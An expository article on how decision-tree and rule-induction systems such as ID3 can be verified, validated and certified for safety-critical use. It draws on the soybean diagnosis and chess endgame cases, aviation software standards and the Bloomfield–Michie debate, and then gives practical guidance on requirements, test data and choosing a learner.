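# Quality assurance and certification of machine-induced rules in safety-critical decisions

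## What machine-induced rules are and why they raise a safety question

A machine-induced rule is an if-then rule that a computer program derived from examples of correct decisions. A programmer normally builds a fault alarm by writing conditions that meet a requirement. A rule-inducing program, or learner, instead searches for conditions that reproduce the correct decisions recorded in a file of past cases. The psychologist Earl Hunt published a simple algorithm of this kind in the 1960s. Builders of expert systems, which are programs that give a specialist's advice and explain it, adopted the idea in the late 1970s and the 1980s.

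They did this because it was hard to get rules by interviewing specialists. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) reports that interviewing typically yielded a few rules per working day, while a complex task could need thousands. Specialists also often cannot say what rules they follow. *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) describes tests at Edinburgh in which experts became unable to state their rules surprisingly early as the task grew more complex. Experts could still supply good examples and name the measurements that mattered.

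Machine-induced rules raise a safety question when a wrong decision can kill. An engineer can usually explain why a handwritten rule sets its alarm at 80 degrees rather than 90. If the rule was induced, the only explanation may be that 80 separated the training examples, and someone then has to judge whether that is good enough for a reactor or a hospital ward.

### Fourteen Saturday mornings

Ross Quinlan, who wrote the learner ID3, illustrated the method with a dataset small enough to work through by hand. Its fourteen examples are Saturday mornings, each described by four attributes: outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature (hot, mild or cool), humidity (high or normal) and wind (yes or no). Each morning also has a label recording whether it suited an unspecified activity. Nine did and five did not.

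From this file ID3 grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests. The top of the tree, its root, tests the outlook. Each path from the root down to a final decision, or leaf, is one rule, and there are five:

- If the outlook is overcast, the morning is suitable.
- If it is sunny and humidity is high, the morning is unsuitable.
- If it is sunny and humidity is normal, the morning is suitable.
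- If it rains and there is wind, the morning is unsuitable.
- If it rains and there is no wind, the morning is suitable.

The same decisions can be written as a rule list, which a computer reads from the top, applying the first rule that fits. In this list, sunny weather with high humidity is unsuitable, rain with wind is unsuitable, and anything else is suitable. The list is shorter, but its last rule covers every situation the earlier rules missed, including any that nobody thought of. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees by voting or adding. A person can read any one of the trees, but a few hundred together are much harder to understand.

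ID3 chooses each test by asking which attribute best sorts the examples into suitable and unsuitable. It measures the mixture with entropy, a quantity from information theory. For a group with *p* suitable and *n* unsuitable examples, the entropy in bits is

$$I(p,n) = -\frac{p}{p+n}\log_2\frac{p}{p+n} - \frac{n}{p+n}\log_2\frac{n}{p+n}$$

A group with only one kind of label has entropy 0, and an even split has entropy 1. For all fourteen mornings, with nine suitable and five unsuitable, the sum is 0.410 + 0.530 = 0.940 bits. Splitting them by outlook gives three smaller groups:

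| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Entropy (bits) | Share of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 | 5/14 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4/14 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 | 5/14 |

The average entropy of the groups, weighted by their size, is 0.694 bits. Testing outlook therefore reduces entropy from 0.940 to 0.694 bits, an information gain of about 0.246 bits. The gain is 0.151 bits for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so ID3 puts outlook at the root. It then repeats the calculation inside each group until every leaf holds one kind of label, and the finished tree does not test temperature at all.

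The four attributes allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 different mornings. The file contains fourteen of them, and the tree extrapolates to the other twenty-two, which is the point of induction. But Quinlan also prints a larger tree that is right on the same fourteen mornings, so the examples alone are not enough to choose which tree to trust on a new one. Quinlan prefers the simpler tree because it is more likely to reflect some real structure in the problem. That preference is sensible, but in a safety-critical rule base it also means that what happens in situations nobody recorded depends partly on a general preference for simple trees.

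For large files, ID3 grows trees in a loop. The program picks a random subset of the examples, called the window, and grows a tree that classifies all of them correctly. It then tests that tree on the rest of the file. If the tree makes no mistakes, the program stops. Otherwise it adds some of the misclassified examples to the window, discards the tree and grows a new one. Quinlan reports that a few rounds were enough for files of up to thirty thousand examples with up to fifty attributes, though Michie mentions nineteen or twenty rounds for a very hard case. Michie also remarks that discarding the tree shocks people, who would rather patch a theory than abandon it. It should concern reviewers too, because a handful of new examples can rearrange a tree they have already read and approved.

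The loop does not guarantee that the rules are correct for cases outside the file. Uncommon cases often matter most in safety work, but Quinlan points out that examples from historical records may omit those that did not occur while the records were kept.

### Soybeans: induced rules against an expert's

An early and much-cited demonstration came from Illinois, where growers phoned an advisory service about diseased soybeans and the hard questions piled up with overworked plant pathologists. *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning* (Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen, 1976), the first report of the work, describes two sets of diagnostic rules. One set came from about forty-five hours of consultation with Barry Jacobsen, a soybean pathologist. A learning program produced the other from data on 307 diseased plants. Thirty-five attributes described each plant and its surroundings,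 such as leaf spots, stem cankers, rainfall and the time of year. A human expert had labelled each plant with one of nineteen diseases.

On 376 new cases, by Michie's account, Jacobsen's rules were right 83% of the time and the induced rules more than 99%. Jacobsen went back to work on the handwritten rules with the computer's help and got them to 93%. Then Jacobsen gave up the contest and adopted the machine's rules as reference material. (Michie counts one error in the 376 cases; Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, count two. Either way it is over 99%.)

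The size of the margin depends on how the diagnoses are scored. In 1983 the Illinois group tested a later version of the system on 340 cases. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, reports that the induced rules' first choice was correct in 97.6% of them, against 71.8% for the expert's rules. Counting the alternative diagnoses the system could also offer raises the figures to 100% and 96.9%, which narrows the gap from 26 points to three. The selection of cases probably changed as well. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the description accompanying the public copy of the data, lists one disease with a single example and notes that earlier work had used only fifteen of the nineteen diseases.

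The public data also had errors. Marion Edwards, who tried to rerun the comparison around 1990, found 144 plants recorded as having normal stems that had lodged, or fallen over. Most of these contradictions disappeared when Edwards assumed that somebody had swapped the codes for yes and no, and correcting them barely changed the overall scores. A disagreement about phyllosticta leaf spot was harder to explain. Correspondence in *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) shows that Jacobsen's rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or lower. The public file supported the induced rule, but a second file from Michalski supported Jacobsen's, and Edwards could not determine which was correct. A pathologist can at least give reasons for a view about rainfall, but the induced rule's only support is the data file.

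Even a short induced rule can be puzzling in this way. The Illinois group describe purple seed stain as one would expect, as a disease that occurs in September or October and makes the seed abnormal and purple. One branch of their induced rule diagnoses the same disease from normal leaves, abnormal seed and normal seed size, without testing for discoloration. Presumably that combination was enough to pick out the disease among the examples. This is a case of opaque derivation, because anyone can read the rule but nothing in it explains why a staining disease can be diagnosed without checking for a stain.

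### The chess tree and Michie's warning

Quinlan's work on chess went further than the soybean rules, which were at least readable enough for Jacobsen to use. In 1978 Michie was teaching at Stanford and set a class the problem of recognizing certain lost positions in the endgame of king and rook against king and knight. Quinlan, a visiting professor, tried the exercise and developed ID3 as a result. *Learning Efficient Classification Procedures and Their Application to Chess End Games* (Quinlan, 1983) reports the experiments that followed.

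The harder version of the problem is to decide whether the knight's side is lost in three ply (a ply is one move by one player). This means the rook's side has a move after which, whatever the reply, it can capture the knight or give checkmate. Chess masters take up to half a minute to judge such a position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan worked out 49 attributes by hand, and ID3 used them to build a decision tree of 177 nodes from 715 examples in 34 seconds of computing. His best handwritten program took months to write, was no more accurate than the tree, and ran at a fifth of the speed.

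Somebody then showed the tree to a chess master, who could not understand any of it. Michie insists that it was "just a total blackout", not a matter of a few obscure patches. His laboratory saw the same problem with other chess material, and industrial partners saw it in circuit-board fault finding and process control.

Michie thought some applications could tolerate a black box, but named control software for nuclear power stations and NORAD, the American system for warning of nuclear attack, as exceptions. A two-year study for the European Economic Community had already found worrying opacity in programs written by hand, and machine induction was a cheap source of code that would add to it.

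Michie and Johnston argue that opacity matters even when a program is right, and their argument applies to opaque systems in general, induced or not. At a conference in 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories demonstrated a chess program that used a precomputed table of four million positions to defend the endgame of king and rook against king and queen. Two International Masters played the queen's side from theoretically won positions and could not win. The program kept separating its king from its rook, which every textbook forbids, and Thompson could only reply that the move was in the table. If such a table controlled air traffic and did something equally strange, a supervisor deciding whether to override it could not tell a brilliant move from a fault. Michie and Johnston write that an officer who hears that twenty missiles are on their way must be able to ask, "What makes you think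 that?"

This argument is good when a human supervisor has time to ask for an explanation. It is weaker when the machine must act within a second, because an explanation would come too late to help. In that case, people need the explanation earlier, when they review the rules before use.

Opacity also depends on how people set up the induction. Michie's remedy was to break a large problem into subproblems that an expert recognizes and to induce a small rule for each. Alen Shapiro did this at Edinburgh for king and pawn against king and rook, with the chess master Danny Kopec choosing the attributes and supplying examples. The result was nine linked rules in terms a player understands. Cendrowska (1987) counted incomprehensible trees among ID3's main weaknesses, attributed them to the induction algorithm itself, and wrote PRISM, a learner that uses a different induction strategy to produce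 separate rules instead of a tree. Muggleton (1986), in *Inductive Acquisition of Expert Knowledge*, describes a tool for building structured rule bases like Shapiro's that also explains its reasoning on demand. These methods make rules easier to read but don't establish that the rules are right, and structuring the problem requires some of the human labour that induction was supposed to save.

Induced rules were soon used outside the laboratory. Michie reports that an insurance company, Hartford Steam Boiler, installed a system that diagnosed faults in transformers costing up to $1.5 million to replace, and engineers induced rules to advise on landing the Space Shuttle. Tree ensembles are still a common choice for tabular data. Emergency departments also use a decision rule from the research network PECARN to help doctors decide which children with head injuries can safely go without a CT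 scan. Its developers derived the rule with a tree-growing method.

### Verification, validation and certification

Showing that such rules are fit for use has three parts. Verification means showing that the rules meet their stated requirements. Validation means showing that the rules, and the requirements themselves, serve the intended use in the real setting. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or independent body that the evidence meets a standard or law.

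Rules can be verified even if nobody understands them. The chess tree has an exact requirement, and a computer can calculate the true answer for every legal position by working backwards from the end of the game. An engineer could compare the tree's answers with these. If they all match, the tree is correct, even though it baffles the master.

Few real problems come with such a table. WILLARD, a thunderstorm forecasting system that Michie describes, was built from about 140 examples out of some nine million possible situations. It did well when its developers compared it with the national forecasting centre on a number of test cases, but nearly all of the nine million situations remained unchecked. Validation is harder still. The soybean rules could agree with every label the pathologists gave and still mislead a grower who misreads a leaf spot, or repeat a mistake the pathologists had made.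 An accuracy figure also counts all errors equally, while a safety assessor cares most about hazardous errors, the wrong decisions that can lead to harm.

When a person writes a rule, an assessor can ask them why it should hold in untested situations and judge the answer, which partly makes up for the limits of testing. An induced rule base has no author to question, so an authority asked to certify it has only the examples, the learner, the rules and the test results to go on.

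## What certification loses when nobody wrote the rules

Civil aviation offers a detailed example of the evidence an assessor normally gets about safety-critical software. Developers of airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C, which assigns each program a level based on the worst effect a malfunction could have. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Developers have to meet more objectives when a failure could do more harm.

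### The chain from requirement to code

The developers refine the requirements for the aircraft system into high-level requirements for the software, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. Then they write the code. Every step must link to the one before it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that each requirement must lead to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the results of those tests. The code must also link back to the requirements. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), this two-way tracing is meant to ensure that every line is there for a reason and no requirement goes unaddressed.

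Suppose a pump bearing is safe up to 90 degrees and its sensor can read as much as 5 degrees low. The alarm must sound before the bearing passes 90, so the programmer sets it to sound at a reading of 85, and a tester tries 84, 85 and 86. An assessor who questions the 85 can trace it to the requirement and the sensor's data sheet. If the owner later fits a sensor that can read 8 degrees low, the same trace shows that the limit has to drop to 82.

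Now suppose a learner works from old pump records. It might set the limit at 83.5 because the hottest healthy bearing in the records read 83 and the coolest failing one read 84. That limit could well be better than the engineer's. But it was not derived from a requirement, and when the owner changes the sensor, nobody can work out from the rule what the new limit should be.

Under DO-178C, testers also look for code that no requirement calls for. They run the requirements-based tests and note which parts of the program never ran. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain that this fails for neural networks because a single random input can exercise all the code, since the behaviour is in the learned numbers and hardly at all in the branches. A decision tree is easier to check, because its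 behaviour is in the branches and testers can see which leaves they have reached. But if the requirements-based tests miss a leaf, the assessor has to decide whether that leaf is unintended, even though nobody had any intention about it.

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers can't meet the tracing objectives for a trained model. But they found a legitimate way around the problem at level D, the lowest level with any objectives. Their method treats the trained model as a set of low-level requirements, for which the standard has no objectives at that level. The same reasoning should work for an induced rule base. It doesn't help at levels A to C, which cover software whose failure could cause the worst accidents.

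These doubts predate the current standard. Cullyer (1989), in *Expert systems and certification*, a paper for a London meeting on legal liability, listed some principles for high-integrity software: formal specification languages, a rigorous development environment, code that engineers can analyse without running it, predictable test coverage, and verification by independent scientists and engineers. Cullyer found it hard to see how the knowledge-based systems of the day would meet them. Induced rules meet some of them rather well. A tree is easy to analyse without running it, and anyone can count its leaves and plan a test for each. But induced rules most obviously lack a specification.

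In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, Rushby (1988) wrote that requirements for AI software generally did not exist, so a failure could go unnoticed until somebody performed an autopsy or stripped down an engine. Rushby also quotes Green and Keyes on a vicious circle in which nobody required verification of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody knew how because nobody had done it.

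Aviation's standards bodies formally took up the question in 2021. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021) reviewed the standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems and assessed whether they were compatible with typical machine learning development. EUROCAE, the European body that shared the work, published its edition as *ER-022* and described it as an analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". That wording is blunter than Cullyer's, but it concerns machine learning in general, and some of the problems do not apply to rules. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), for instance, points out that some AI models can give different outputs for identical inputs, whereas a fixed decision tree always takes the same attribute values to the same leaf. Its other complaint, that no requirements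 document specifies what comes out of training, does apply to rules.

### Unreadable, unexplained and unrepeatable

People call induced rules opaque for three separate reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Some rule bases, such as Quinlan's chess tree or an ensemble of several hundred trees, are too big or too tangled to read. Human reviewers can contribute little, so the evidence has to come from testing and computer analysis. Michie's remedy of splitting the problem into smaller parts applies here.

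Other rules are short and clear but have an opaque derivation, meaning that no reason is stated for them. The soybean rule that diagnosed purple seed stain without checking for a stain is one example, and the 83.5-degree alarm is another. Making these rules shorter wouldn't help. A specialist may be able to supply a useful reason afterwards, but the learner didn't use that reason to derive the rule, so the exact threshold may be unrelated to it.

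The remaining problem arises when nobody can repeat the derivation. A team may have lost the example file or the learner's settings, or never recorded the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. ID3 picks its first window at random, so two runs on the same file can produce different trees. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the car industry's functional safety standard, describes the same instability in more powerful models such as neural networks and notes that it makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse.

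A lost derivation matters most when something has gone wrong. If investigators find a mislabelled example after an accident, they will want to correct it, rerun the learner and see which rules change. Without the original settings and seed, they can't tell whether a rule changed because of the correction or because the settings or seed were different.

Ordinary record-keeping prevents this. Dmitriev and colleagues find that DO-178C's rules for controlling and archiving project data work for machine learning at every level, though large datasets need special attention. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* summarizes guidelines from a runway-detection project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean. The guidelines recommend that data be traceable to its origins and that learning be repeatable. But repeating a derivation only confirms that 83.5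 separated the examples, and an engineer with the necessary files can regenerate an ensemble exactly without being able to interpret it.

### Bloomfield against Bratko and Michie

*Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, Brian Bloomfield's 1986 paper in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, discusses rules that come without reasons. Bloomfield, of the Open University, had examined Expert-Ease, a commercial package that induced decision trees from up to about 300 examples. The paper begins with the philosophical problem of induction. Any number of general rules fit a given set of observations, and logic can't prove any of them true unless the observations cover every case. Someone who has seen only white swans can't be sure the next one will be white.

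Practitioners let the computer propose rules and asked an expert to reject the implausible ones. Bloomfield thought this a weak safeguard and borrowed an example from a critic named Fox. If every patient in a file has a different age, then age separates the diagnoses perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. An expert will spot an error that obvious but is much more likely to miss a false rule that sounds sensible. Experts may not work by rules at all, in which case their feeling that a rule looks right is poor evidence for it.

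Bloomfield also gave Expert-Ease ten points on a plane, four of them on the line where X equals Y, and asked for a rule to recognize the line. Instead of the obvious rule, "X equals Y", the program produced a tree that divided the plane into areas of yes and areas of no. A tree that compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold can only cut out rectangles, and any rectangle bigger than a single point includes points off the line. The tree classified all ten examples correctly but did not capture the relation between X and Y.

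This might be tolerable for many uses, but Bloomfield noted that some advocates wanted induced rules for aircraft take-off and landing and for controlling nuclear power installations. Bloomfield argued that developers should consider the consequences of wrong decisions before choosing induction, and proposed six conditions for a suitable problem. The most demanding is that "more substantial arguments" must back up the rules' surface plausibility, and induced rules have nothing like a mathematical proof to support them.

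Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied mainly from experience. They cited the soybean result as evidence that experts do supply good examples even when they can't supply good rules. They argued that a poor choice of attributes harms handwritten rules just as badly, and that the X-equals-Y example showed only that a rule can't express more than its vocabulary allows. They replied to the age example that newer learners could detect and drop an irrelevant attribute, provided the file was not too small. Michie declared an interest as a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.

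The reply did not mention aircraft or reactors, which is a little odd, since Michie had called a black box intolerable in nuclear control software.

In Bloomfield, in *More comments on rule induction*, the complaint is that Bratko and Michie had answered only three of seven concerns. The most useful part of this second paper is about what happens when two examples have identical attribute values and different labels. The developer adds an attribute that tells them apart, and the contradiction disappears. But the new attribute may have no significance beyond separating those two cases. To find out, somebody has to ask the expert why it should matter, and that is the slow work induction was supposed to avoid. (Supplying examples wasn't always painless either: the chess endgame specialist John Roycroft, according to Bloomfield, knew of a case that was "traumatic".)

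 With handwritten rules, Bloomfield argued, the interviewer can make the expert justify every item as it goes in, including the causes behind it.

Bratko and Michie had the better evidence on accuracy. Jacobsen could presumably have given a reason for each handwritten soybean rule, yet those rules got 17% of the new cases wrong. For certification, though, Bloomfield's point is the one that needs an answer. A reason shows an assessor when a rule should stop working, as the sensor error does for the pump alarm, and test scores on past cases can't show that.

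### Checking the output instead of trusting the learner

Bloomfield accepted that induction was useful where all the cases are known, as in some chess endings. This suggests that if somebody can check everything a learner produces, it doesn't matter how the learner produced it.

Aviation already applies this principle to development tools. Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool (produce evidence that it can be trusted) when the tool replaces or shortens a required process and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how. The Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms in a topic paper that the principle also applies to tools that developers use to build most classes of qualified tool.

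The amount of evidence depends on the harm the tool could do. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing v2.0*, from a vendor of testing tools, gives the levels, where TQL-1 is the most demanding and TQL-5 the least:

| Kind of tool | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
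| It checks, and also justifies cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It checks, and could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A learner that writes rules for a level A system would fall in the top row, at TQL-1. Even if its developers qualified it at that level, they would not have shown that its rules are good. Qualifying a program that translates a design into code is worthwhile because a correct translation preserves a design that somebody has already approved. Qualifying ID3 would show that it calculates information gain correctly, but a correct implementation will still turn bad examples into bad rules.

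It makes more sense to leave the learner unqualified and qualify a separate program that checks the rules. That program can be much simpler than the learner, and according to the table it needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5, even at level A.

EASA (2026) gave this approach some support in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. The paper states that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification", but that a tool needs qualification if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without such verification. The passage is about AI tools that approved aviation organizations use, so applying it to a learner that writes airborne rules goes beyond its original scope. The same paper states that a machine-learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". A developer who hopes to show EASA only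 the finished rules and a checker's report should therefore expect questions about the training examples.

"Fully" and "independently" are both strict conditions. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a trained model is correct by construction on its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so running the rules on the examples that produced them meets neither condition. Testing on examples held back from the same file is better, but those examples cover only some situations and will also contain any systematic mistake the oracle made.

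### If the specification is complete, why induce?

To verify the decision in every possible situation, a checker must already have the right decision for each one. A developer who has that could apparently program it directly, without the learner. Salay and colleagues come close to making this a rule for cars when they say that the standard can require conventional programming where engineers can fully specify a function.

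This is not always right, because recognizing a correct answer can be much easier than producing one quickly. The chess problem had an exact specification, and Quinlan's induced tree was still useful for its speed. A developer could run a check for days before release and then install a rule base that answers in a fraction of a second. For problems like that, induction with a complete check is a good way to make a fast program, and the lack of reasons hardly matters.

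Most problems that attract people to induction, however, come with examples instead of a specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that data may sometimes be the only way to specify a function, and concludes that the dataset then becomes part of the specification and must meet the same standards of correctness and completeness. But the rules also decide cases that the dataset leaves out. The white paper lists identifying behaviour that training has added, and deciding whether to accept it, as an open challenge for developers. In the Saturday mornings example, an expert could review all twenty-two unrecorded combinations in a few minutes, but WILLARD has millions of unrecorded weather situations, too many to review one by one.

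The better reply to the objection is that developers can specify part of the behaviour, and the safety-critical part may be the easiest to specify. Rushby separated an AI system's desired competency, or how well it should perform, from its minimum competency, or how badly it is allowed to perform. The example was AALPS, a system at the research institute SRI that planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could say exactly what the best loading plan was, but the minimum requirement was precise. Crews might drop the equipment by parachute, moving heavy loads around inside the aircraft first, so the aerodynamic trim had to stay within certain limits at every stage of unloading to keep the aircraft stable. A second program could read each plan, calculate the centre of gravity at each stage and reject any plan that broke the limits.

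Salay and colleagues make a similar proposal for recognizing pedestrians, a task nobody can fully specify. Engineers can use the fact that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall to filter out false detections or to check a model after training. Salay and colleagues also suggest restricting the learned component to a defined set of known safe behaviours.

This reply works only as far as the stated requirements go. A loading plan can keep the aircraft stable and still put the ammunition on the wrong plane. A nine-foot limit removes some false pedestrians but doesn't help when the system misses a real one, which is the error that kills people. Where the partial requirements don't cover a case, the decision still depends on the examples and the learner.

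Partial requirements are also hardest to write where there is the least theory. Rushby expected them to be most practical for systems that optimize something, since it is often easy to check that a solution is at least valid. In medical diagnosis, where there is no deep model of the problem, Rushby saw almost no alternative to comparing the system with human experts. Even where the knowledge exists, somebody has to collect it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that safety requirements for learning systems are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated human expectations, and may conflict.

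The requirements used to check a rule also have to come from a source other than its training data. If a developer works out the pump's safe limit from the same records that trained the learner, bad readings from a faulty sensor will corrupt both the rule and the check, so the check won't catch the error. The developer could instead take the limit from the bearing's design data or a test to destruction.

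## Setting the requirements, preparing the examples and choosing the learner

Before running a learner, a developer has to settle which errors matter, where the rules will be used and whose decisions the examples will record, as well as the bearing's design limit. These choices are important because the learner reduces the errors its developers tell it to count, on the examples they supply.

### Intended use, operational domain and hazardous errors

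The statement of intended use should name the decision, who acts on it and how much time they have. For example, a waterworks might want induced rules that warn an operator of failing pump bearings. The operator then has about ten minutes to switch to a standby pump. If the owner later sets the same rules to stop the pump automatically, that is a new use, because a false alarm would then cut off the water.

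The operational domain is the range of conditions in which the rules may run. For the pump, it might be one model of bearing, shaft speeds between 900 and 1,800 revolutions per minute, a room between 5 and 40 degrees, and working sensors. The developer must also state what happens outside that range. According to Bloomfield, Expert-Ease queried a new case if a named attribute had an undefined value, but it accepted any value from −32,766 to 32,767 for a numerical attribute. It would have sent a temperature of 4,000 degrees down one of the branches without a query. Bloomfield also expected different users to treat the same odd case differently, since people tend to fit ambiguous evidence into the pattern they already see. A written instruction, such as "outside these ranges, ignore the rules and inspect the pump", leaves less to the user's judgement.

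Some rules can be trusted in only part of their domain. Narteni (2025), in *Reliability Assessment Methods for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, looks for "safety regions", areas of the attribute space where the error on a chosen class stays below a set level, and suggests raising an alert whenever a case falls outside them. One version uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of possible labels and limits how often the set omits the right one. This limit holds on average for cases like those used to calibrate it, so it is not guaranteed for a new make of pump.

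The requirements next list the hazardous errors, with a tolerable rate for each. Suppose bearings at the waterworks overheat twice a year and the owner will accept one unnoticed overheating in a century. That is one miss in 200 events, or 0.5%. False alarms are less serious, but operators who get several a week will stop responding, so the owner allows one a month. If the rules make a decision every minute, that is one false alarm in about 43,000 decisions. Overall accuracy can't replace these two rates, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right nearly every minute of the year but miss every failure. The developer should settle the rates early, because they determine how many failing bearings the test data must contain.

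### Attributes, and ten points on a plane

Bloomfield's ten points on and around the line X = Y also show how much harm one missing attribute can do. The four on the line were (1,1), (3,3), (6,6) and (10,10), and the other six were (0,1), (1,0), (2,1), (5,1), (6,7) and (8,9). Working through ID3's gain calculation on these points can give a tree equivalent to this rule list:

- If X is 9 or more, the point is on the line.
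- If Y is 7 or more, it is off the line.
- If Y is 2 or more, it is on the line.
- If X is 2 or more, it is off the line.
- If X or Y is 0, it is off the line.
- Anything else is on the line.

The list fits all ten examples but correctly classifies only 58 of the 121 whole-number points from (0,0) to (10,10). A program that always answered "off the line" would get 110 right. If the developer adds an attribute recording whether X equals Y, the tree needs only one test and gets all 121 right. More examples would make the patches smaller but would never produce that relation.

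The same thing can happen with pumps. The important quantity may be how much hotter the bearing is than the room. A tree that has only the two separate temperatures must approximate a sloping boundary with a staircase of thresholds. Reviewers can look for signs of this problem: the tree keeps testing the same attributes, it grows as examples arrive, and its leaves hold very few cases. Each of the six rules above, for instance, rests on at most two examples.

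Michie found that when experts named redundant attributes, the learner left them out of the rule. But a learner can't report that an attribute is missing.

Examples with identical attribute values but different labels set a minimum number of errors for any rule base. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) shows how to count them. If ten examples match on every attribute and three have the less common label, any rule base will get at least three of them wrong. A developer can add up these unavoidable errors before inducing any rules. If the total is too high, the developer needs better attributes or cleaner labels, because changing the learner won't reduce it.

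Someone should also check when each value becomes known. A field called "technician sent" would predict failing bearings very well in old records, but it would still be empty when the alarm decision has to be made.

### Choosing the oracle

The oracle, the source of the correct decisions, can be an expert, an exhaustive computation or the observed outcome. Sometimes a developer can choose among these. Michie describes a student at Illinois, Helmut Braun, who built a system to forecast the Dow Jones index over fourteen days. Braun tried two oracles, several years of a professional forecaster's archived predictions and the actual behaviour of the index.

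Any mistakes in an expert's labels end up in both the rules and the tests. The transformer-fault system at Hartford Steam Boiler agreed with the expert it was based on in all thirty test cases. This is good evidence that the system copied the expert faithfully, but little evidence that the expert was right. A second expert who labels some of the cases without seeing the first expert's answers can expose individual errors, but not errors that a whole profession shares. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) includes a letter to chess grandmasters about two endgames in which computed tables had proved the specialist books wrong. In one, two bishops against a knight, the stronger side always wins, even against a famous defensive position. Anyone who had labelled examples from the books would have built the mistake into the rules.

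A computed oracle can have bugs. Michie and Hayes-Michie set out to validate a chess table the only way they knew, by building another from scratch and comparing the two. Meanwhile, moving their existing chess software to a different make of computer uncovered discrepancies that took five months to debug, partly because the two machines stored bytes in a different order. Outside chess, the computation is usually a simulation, which also leaves out whatever its developers didn't think to model.

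Although outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, they are affected by what people did. If a technician replaces a bearing, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Similarly, asthma can look protective in pneumonia records because doctors treat patients with asthma more intensively. Outcome data is therefore most misleading where people already recognize the danger and act on it.

Language models now serve as oracles too. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a model answers the cases that a growing tree can't yet decide, and the tree stores the answers as rules. When a later answer contradicts a rule, the program splits the rule at the first attribute on which the two cases differ. The program uses a rule only after the model has confirmed it in more than one episode, which catches erratic answers but not a wrong answer that the model repeats.

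### Coverage and locked test data

Bloomfield wanted the training set to be a comprehensive record of the expertise in its domain. A developer can check this by counting the examples for each combination of operating conditions. For instance, three bands of shaft speed, four of room temperature and two lubricants make 24 combinations, and the developer counts the healthy and failing bearings in each. If a combination has no examples, the developer can either have pumps run on a test rig to provide them or remove those conditions from the operational domain.

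The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with four bands each make about a million cells, but their 45 pairs have only 720 cells in total. A developer can therefore cover every pair and then add the larger combinations that engineers consider dangerous. This is much weaker than full coverage, so the developer should document which of the two was achieved.

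Developers also need to decide how to handle missing readings. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced missing numbers with the average, as is common in research. In a pump alarm, this would replace a dead sensor's missing reading with the average bearing temperature. Treating "no reading" as a separate value is safer because a rule can then test for it.

Failures are usually rare in records, so developers often duplicate failing cases or collect more of them for training. Angelino and colleagues rebalanced the training examples in police data on whether a stopped person was carrying a weapon, but left the test examples in their natural proportions. Rebalancing the test examples too would have made the number of false alarms look much lower than an officer would experience.

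The developer should set the test data aside before anyone explores the file. The data should be split by pump, because consecutive readings from one bearing are nearly identical. It also helps if somebody outside the team holds the test file and logs each use, because once developers adjust the rules in response to a test result, those cases have become training data. Data from another site makes a harder test. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) trained a checklist on cystic fibrosis patients in Britain and tested it on patients in Canada.

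### Choosing a learner whose output people can check

Several learners will often do about equally well. Angelino and colleagues compared nine learners on predicting whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. They found no significant differences in test accuracy, which varied far more between portions of the data than between learners. When learners perform this similarly, the developer may as well pick the one whose output is easiest to check.

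ID3 and its relatives are greedy: they choose the best test at each step and never reconsider it. They are fast, but can produce a bigger tree than the problem needs. Limiting depth keeps the tree readable, since a tree four tests deep has at most sixteen rules, but some leaves will then contain a mixture of labels. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) recommends tuning each learner and comparing them with and without the same size limit. It also warns that results from small datasets, or from trees only two tests deep, often don't carry over to larger ones. For safety work, the most useful comparison is the number of hazardous errors each learner's trees make at a size reviewers can read.

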